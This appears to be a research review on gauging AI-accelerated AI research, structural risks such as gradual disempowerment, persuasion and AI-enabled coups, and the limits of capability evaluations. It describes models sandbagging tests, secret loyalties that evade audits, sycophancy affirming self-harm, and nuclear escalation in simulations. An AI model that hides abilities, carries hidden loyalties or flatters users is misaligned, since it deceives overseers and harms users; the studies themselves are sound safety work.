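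The time horizon is therefore better for comparing successive models than for estimating what they can do in an office. It is less useful for detecting automated research, because the work that can't be scored automatically may be the 20% that limits progress on the other 80%.

In November 2026, METR tried to measure some of the abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues reported that these abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Building longer tasks and timing people on them costs more. People have to mark tasks that call for judgement, and they can disagree about the marks. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects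 trends on tasks that need judgement to stay hard to establish. An early warning of automated research would probably have to come from these tasks.

### What faster coding says about faster research

Another approach is to check whether research is already going faster. A company could learn this from its own records, but the simplest records are misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools, but added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models would imply that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about quality.

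Controlled trials have become hard to run. METR's trial with experienced software developers in early 2025 found that tasks took 19% longer with AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR believes developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, but considers its newer data very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026). It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

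Asking staff how much AI speeds them up is easier than measuring it, but people are poor judges of their own speed. When Anthropic's employees reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would be much larger than writing code four times faster, because it would have to help the company as much as if everyone did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking.

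### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

In February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it.

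The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that METR thought could skew the replies. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". The larger problem was that Anthropic considered the full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up a lot before then. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field since its release.

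That last kind of evidence is available only after release, so it cannot support a decision to release a model. It is also weak when a company uses a model internally for months and says little about it.

By August, Anthropic's claim had become more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

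In both reviews, METR and Anthropic agreed that a catastrophe was unlikely at the time. They disagreed about whether Anthropic had good enough evidence and had noticed in time that the situation was changing. Because the danger of faster AI research is that it leaves less time to respond, a late warning is a serious failure even if no harm has followed.

### The October assessment

METR published the second review alongside its assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which 2.5 full-time staff had carried out between 12 August and 29 October. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main figures, which are based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5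 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share. Faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, though factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Some answers in informal polls were as high as a twelvefold gain, but METR gave these answers little weight. No AI system had yet carried out a major, high-impact piece of model training by itself.

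If progress is running at 2.0 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old pace. AI is then multiplying progress by 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7.

According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The full version therefore may not settle the matter. The published part also has known weaknesses, since the ratio would be inflated if Anthropic had tuned its models to the benchmarks in the index or started from an unusually slow pace.

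The shape of the curve is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it fits fairly well with one jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a jump with no lasting acceleration was a defensible reading of the public models, but that the company's unreleased models rule it out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop running largely without people.) Both accounts include some acceleration, and the milder estimate is well within METR's range.

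Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from better methods as well as more chips, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power. If the two matter equally, the square-root formula means labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy ideas are also running out faster. That gain is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day.

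The result is close to the highest answers in the staff polls, but it depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour counted for two thirds and computing power for one third, the middle step would give about 3 to 5 times instead of 4 to 9. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but it shows why even a doubling can be alarming, since bottlenecks would already have absorbed most of a much larger gain in labour.

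Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. That seems right at METR's central estimate, but not at the lower end of its range.

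Cotra estimates that naively extrapolating the acceleration gives superintelligence within about a year. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. Outsiders therefore lack the evidence to judge whether to expect a steady doubling or runaway acceleration.

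### OpenAI's pretraining record

Later in November, OpenAI published a measure that avoids several of these problems. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, records how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of word fragments in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each 0.6 would have a loss of 0.51. A base model predicting fragments has no scorer to fool and no fixed set of tasks to run out of.

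OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The change looks dramatic, but AI may not have caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. In this account, a model from about March 2026 combined two years of ordinary human research, and OpenAI followed it with larger training runs using computing power that was already available. This explanation fits the date of the break well, and it is a strong alternative partly because the steep line covers less than a year and rests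 on few models.

Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in an earlier acceleration. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. Better training for particular kinds of work can therefore look like a general acceleration or not show up at all, depending on the measure.

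The opposite puzzle appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two capability indexes did not. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a longer output, such as written reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next fragment of text without improving as much on tasks where it can use thousands of fragments to think.

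Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record hoping that developers would use loss to set common limits and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He said the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that limits based on loss have drawbacks. A company held to a given loss would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods.

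The next few models should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used its stored-up ideas and chips. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the steep decline should continue into 2027, even without an unusual increase in computing power.

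## Harms without a single attack or a rogue system

If AI research keeps speeding up, the governments, companies and armies that would have to respond will be using AI themselves. That could end in catastrophe even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Institutions might stop needing people and so stop serving them. A small group might use obedient AI systems to seize power. Rival states and companies might hand decisions to AI or skip safety work because they expect the others to.

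### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how people could lose influence bit by bit. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police, so a government that ruins its citizens' lives damages itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

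The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in most jobs, including jobs in government and the arts.
2. Competition pushes companies and states to make the switch, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. As institutions depend less on people, people lose both kinds of influence over them.
4. Losses in one area spread to others, for example when companies use their new wealth to shape laws and public opinion, until people can no longer recover what they have lost.

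In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 in wages. If AI makes it ten times larger while labour's share falls to 6%, wages still total 60. Workers are no poorer, but their smaller share of income gives businesses much less reason to cater to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities.

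Profits from AI could affect governments the way oil revenue does, by making them less dependent on taxpayers and letting them buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison has limits, since Norway has enormous oil revenue and remains a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needed Norwegians to run the country.

Tom Davidson doubts that this process would disempower everyone. He points out in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people would still own capital after wages disappeared. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax the systems' income. Power would probably concentrate among owners and officials. Davidson finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite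 well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply. If the state taxes AI and shares out the money, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Ownership has the same weakness because owners rely on courts and police to enforce their rights. People can also keep formal power but lose control in practice. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to spend it. However, British monarchs lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, which is very different from a gradual loss that nobody noticed.

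*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* criticizes many readers for accepting the economic step but avoiding its implications for states and culture. Davidson, however, addresses all three. His objection works well against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to the billions of people who own almost no capital. He accepts that markets and competition could strip most people of power without anyone plotting to take it.

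People might also fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues from sociology that accounts like this one, and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. These accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be historically unusual. Davidson adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

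Whether resistance works depends a lot on its timing. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers would therefore have the most bargaining power while their wages were rising and they had little reason to strike. Jedlička is right that these scenarios leave out a great deal of politics, which makes them less reliable as forecasts, but this doesn't show that the politics would turn out well.

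### How well AI persuades people

Part of the argument is that AI could change what people want as well as what they can afford. A company that controlled a popular chatbot could also try to change what people want deliberately. Persuasion is the closest ability to this that researchers have measured, and two large studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how much it matters.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

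| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

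AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The models averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

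In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group's. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. After a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

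An earlier study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements. But in all of these experiments, the researchers had arranged the persuasive conversations.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot service that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

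The eight-week stealth campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth campaign would shift about 1% of votes (95% interval −1.6% to 3.7%) and the open conversation about 21%.

The stealthy chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages but were no more persuaded, so rarity alone does not explain the chatbot's limited effect. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the stealthy chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep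 using it.

The two studies are compatible because AI is very persuasive once someone is in a long conversation about politics, but such conversations are rare. A company might influence people more than this chatbot did if it trained a model specifically to persuade, or slanted its answers on many subjects for years. That would also give outsiders more chances to notice, because persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

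Neither study shows the effect on a whole society. When both sides of a campaign use AI, their efforts may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. The experiments also measure opinions, but people could lose power without changing their opinions if governments no longer had any reason to act on those opinions.

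### A small group with obedient AI systems

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, or at least to stay quiet. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought that AI could remove this need.

An invented example shows how strong the obstacle is. Suppose that each person in a plot has a 1% chance of refusing or warning someone, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of staying intact. The chance rises to 37% with 100 people and 82% with 20. Real refusals are not independent, since people often wait to see what others do. But the example shows that AI could make a coup much easier without replacing everyone.

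Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person and ignore the law. Someone involved in training a model could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until a ministry or army uses it, then acts on that loyalty. A group could also have exclusive access to the strongest models and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design. Faster research makes exclusive access more valuable. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead gives the same advantage that a one-year lead used to give.

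The best objection is that power also depends on physical things, such as barracks held by soldiers and power stations run by people. Several companies also have models of similar strength, and models might refuse to help with a coup. These are good reasons to think such a coup would be difficult now, but weaker reasons for confidence about the future, because armies and companies have strong incentives to automate. Refusals offer little protection against a model's developer, which can use a version that doesn't refuse. A sitting head of state also already controls the army and needs a technical lead only over domestic opponents.

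A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to monitor them. If the systems had aims of their own, this would make it much easier for them to take over.

Evaluators can test whether a model will help plan an illegal seizure of power, and whether its response changes when the request appears to come from a stranger, a president or the model's own developer. A secret loyalty is much harder to find. If a model changes its behaviour only for one person or in one building, a tester who does not know the trigger could run thousands of tests without detecting the change. Public audits that might catch a biased chatbot would miss behaviour that appeared only on a ministry's private network.

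Examining the organisation would probably be more useful. An auditor could check whether anyone can train or instruct a powerful model without a second person's approval, whether models used internally have the same safeguards as public ones, and who can delete the logs. This requires access that companies currently grant voluntarily, and a government planning a coup would be unlikely to grant it.

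### Pressure from rivals

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the report and correctly decided it was a false alarm. Armies want AI largely because it can analyse information and suggest responses faster than people can. If one side speeds up, its rival has a reason to do the same, and both have less time to question a warning as Petrov did. The danger is greater if AI systems tend to recommend escalation.

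Two simulations give some evidence on that tendency. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models publicly declared their intentions and privately chose their actions, so they could bluff. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

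The results depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose, so someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it harmless.

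The second simulation is much larger but simpler. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, individual models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions.

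That inconsistency makes it hard to tell from a few tests whether a model is aggressive or cautious, and an adviser whose recommendation changes between runs is itself a concern. But the simulations are weak evidence about how a real crisis would end, because no army is known to settle nuclear crises by having a chatbot choose from five options, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use these weapons.

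The pledges do not cover everything that leads up to the decision. A leader who has five minutes and sees only the options an AI system has ranked still makes the final choice, but with much less control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in military systems could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until it is gone, and suggests tracking it over time. An army could record how long officers take to review a recommendation and how often they overrule it. If the review time falls from ten minutes to one and officers almost never disagree, their approval may have become a formality, though a very reliable system could produce the same pattern.

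AI companies face a similar problem with safety testing. Suppose two companies share a market worth 10. If one skips its tests and releases early, it gets 8 and its rival gets 2. Whenever either company skips its tests, the expected harm to each company also rises by 2.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A skips | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

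A company gains 1 by skipping its tests, whatever its rival does. If both skip them, each ends up with 1 instead of 5.

Davidson replies that the leading companies and states are few and meet repeatedly, so they can cooperate. He is right in this example under fairly mild conditions. If each company stops testing for good once it sees the other skip, both do better by testing as long as the chance of another round is at least 20%. But each must be able to see whether the other tested, which is difficult when companies use their models internally long before release. A company might also believe that its next model will give it a permanent lead, and so see no reason to protect future cooperation. Outside checks would make skipped tests easier to detect but would do little to deter a company that expects a permanent lead.

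### Why tests of one model miss these harms

A model can pass every test and still contribute to a harm that appears only when many institutions use it. Suppose human loan officers wrongly reject 5% of good applicants and an AI model wrongly rejects 2%. Any test of the model would show an improvement. If officers at three banks make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject a good applicant is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three banks use the same model, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is 1 in 50. Switching to the model therefore makes a good applicant 160 times as likely to be rejected by all three banks.

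Testing a model by itself also leaves out how people and institutions react to it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from what people want while each AI system follows its instructions correctly. A propensity evaluation would find nothing wrong with any of these systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that a gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Much of the work of managing it must therefore happen after models are released, and must address how society uses them and whether people can still meet their needs.

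Evaluations can also overestimate a system's effect. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot that produced a shift of about 1 point in use, but a test of persuasiveness alone would have predicted about 21 points. They recommend that evaluations also measure how often persuasive content reaches people.

| Pathway | Measured on a model | Measured in an organisation | Measured in an economy or state |
|---|---|---|---|
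| Gradual disempowerment | Ability to persuade | Share of major decisions and spending that AI controls without human review | Income going to workers and to AI; whether votes still change policy |
| Seizure of power | Willingness to help with a coup; hidden loyalties | Who can train or instruct models alone | How many people a coup would need |
| Rivalry | Tendency to escalate; consistency | Time for human review; time spent on safety tests | Whether rivals shorten reviews and tests together |

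Most existing AI evaluations belong in the model column. Payne's games go a little further because they test how models react to one another, but they include no parliament or public. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real AI use for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment, which is narrower and less permanent than the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The risk it describes is that teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. It does not treat deferring to AI as a problem in itself.

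Some indicators already exist for whole economies, such as labour's share of income. They could be slow to warn of a problem, and wages could mislead if they rise before they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statistics that measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture and politics, they suggest tracking how much popular content AI produces and how complex laws are becoming.

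It would still be hard to know when to act on such numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people can depend heavily on AI without being disempowered, and that disempowerment is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as an open research question. Developers can use capability thresholds to decide when to add protections, but governments have no comparable threshold for recognizing that their citizens are losing control. A government that had stopped depending on its citizens might also have little reason to set one.

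## What a capability evaluation can and cannot show

AI developers have capability thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated research. If a new model's test results stay below all of them, the developer can argue that releasing it carries an acceptable risk. The argument needs four premises:

1. The evaluations cover the pathways that matter.
2. They draw out what the system can do.
3. The system behaves under evaluation as it will behave in use.
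4. The results change decisions, so a bad result would have led the developer to add protections, wait or stop.

Outsiders can treat a release as evidence of safety only if they assume that the company would have held the model back after bad results. A capability evaluation depends most heavily on the premises that its tests cover the relevant dangerous abilities and draw out what the model can do. Neither premise fully holds today, although developers could close some of the gaps.

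### Whether the tests cover the danger

Evaluators list the ways a model could cause serious harm, design a proxy task for each, and try to get the model to complete it. A proxy task is a safer stand-in for something that can't be tested directly, such as an attack on a real water plant. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that this procedure assumes the list is complete and the proxies are good stand-ins. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, but this argument does not depend on a high estimate of the risk.

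For misuse, the list of routes to harm has to include every route an attacker would find. Evaluators can hire virologists and professional hackers to help, and they at least know what an attacker is trying to achieve. For a system acting outside human control, the list would also need routes that the system could find but people would not. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify assuming that the list includes them.

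Suppose a model has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the tests cover the pathways that make up 80% of that risk. Even if the tests were perfect and found nothing, a risk of about 0.2% would remain. In practice, nobody knows what share of the risk the tests cover, and developers tend to discover gaps late. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to reveal that a version of GPT-4o flattered users to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

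Red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for anything that goes wrong, helps find dangers that nobody has listed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

A model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if nobody could cause the harm in question without the skill it tests. For example, evaluators might test whether a model can write malicious software from scratch. A model that fails could still be very useful to a criminal who already has most of the software and needs help adapting it.

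An evaluation has construct validity if its score measures the danger it is named after. The biology results show that this can't be assumed. Models far outscored virologists on written questions but gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives other reasons for doubt. Models can often get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts. Their training data may also include the questions, and most developers do not track or disclose whether it does.

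A benchmark can also miss a change that matters to users. In one study described in the same report, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

Even a valid test stops being useful for showing safety once it is saturated, meaning most models score near the top. A perfect score on AISI's 12-hour cyber tasks shows that a model can do 12-hour tasks, but a developer needs a test that the model fails to argue that it cannot manage a 100-hour attack.

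### Why success proves more than failure

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model's success at a task sets a lower bound on its ability, but failure does not set an upper bound. Similarly, a weightlifter who lifts 100 kilograms can lift at least that much, but a failed attempt at 120 kilograms is harder to interpret, because the lifter may have been tired or used poor technique.

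On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the model a better scaffold without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

A failure is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let d be the chance that the test reveals the ability if it is there. After a failure, the probability that the model has it anyway is

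q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and their test has an 80% chance of revealing the ability if the model has it. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has the ability falls to about 17%. If the test has only a 30% chance of revealing the ability, the probability falls to 41%. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the first test revealed an ability the model had only about one time in twenty, so a failure on any one flaw should have lowered a 50% estimate only to 49%. The evaluators had no way to know this until someone built the better scaffold.

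Elicitation is therefore as important as the choice of task, and it depends partly on how much money the tester spends. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examines how agents perform when they can process more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before the tester stops them. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million.

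The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are usually the ones that matter for a catastrophe. It also distorts the measured trend in capability, because newer models make better use of a high limit. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber capability was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

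Attackers may use a model for years after evaluators have to reach a decision about it. Tokens tend to get cheaper and scaffolds better over time, so an attack that is too expensive during testing may be affordable a year later.

The gains from more computing were largest in areas such as code and mathematics, where an agent can check its own work and try again. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI therefore wants evaluators to report how the score changes as the budget grows. A score that stops rising well before the limit is much better evidence of inability than a single failed run, although a different scaffold might still raise it.

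### Safety margins and arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the simplest kind, developers argue that the system cannot do the dangerous thing. Tests cannot prove this, so developers need a way to allow for capabilities they may have missed.

To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need to get more out of the model than any attacker could, but they do not have to find its absolute limit. They can use a version that does not refuse, train it further on the dangerous task and spend more on each attempt, none of which a criminal with an ordinary account can do. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and that a government might be better at this work than the evaluators.

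They think the problem is much worse for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no person knew how to draw out, or pick up a missing skill from material it comes across while working. This is a reasonable concern about future systems. It is probably less serious for present agents, which still depend on scaffolds and large token budgets that evaluators can also supply.

Developers can also allow for missed ability with a safety margin, by adding protections well before test results reach the dangerous level. Suppose the attack that worries a developer would take an expert 42 hours. If a larger budget can multiply a model's time horizon by seven, as in AISI's results, the developer should stop relying on the model's inability to carry out the attack once its measured horizon reaches 6 hours. If the horizon could double before the next round of tests, this threshold drops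 to 3 hours. It should be lower still if attackers would accept a small chance of success.

A safety margin works only if ability grows gradually enough for a test to catch it before it becomes dangerous. Safety frameworks often look for precursors, easier skills that developers expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that one improvement may produce both at once. The sudden jump in results on AISI's Zero Energy range supports their objection. Measures that rise more smoothly, such as the share of steps completed, might give earlier warning than a count of complete solutions.

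Arguments from inability are also running out. For known biological weapons, Anthropic already has to rely on safeguards instead.

### Models that hold back

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, would make a failure even less informative. A model might do it to avoid restrictions, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways a model's ability could be hidden. A developer might try to train away a dangerous skill but only hide it. Training a model not to refuse could leave it giving poor answers instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail particular tests.

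Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI split into two teams to find out whether testers would notice a model sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. It also gave models odd habits that might look suspicious but did not affect their scores. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

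The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activity inside the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three honest ones as sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, and got two right, the same score they would have had by labelling all five as sandbagging.

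After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so the method was unreliable for catching sandbaggers. That matters little for a capability evaluation, because the tester wants to know the most that each model can do, and one example is unlikely to teach a model a substantial new skill. Where correct answers exist, training a model briefly before testing it seems a sensible default.

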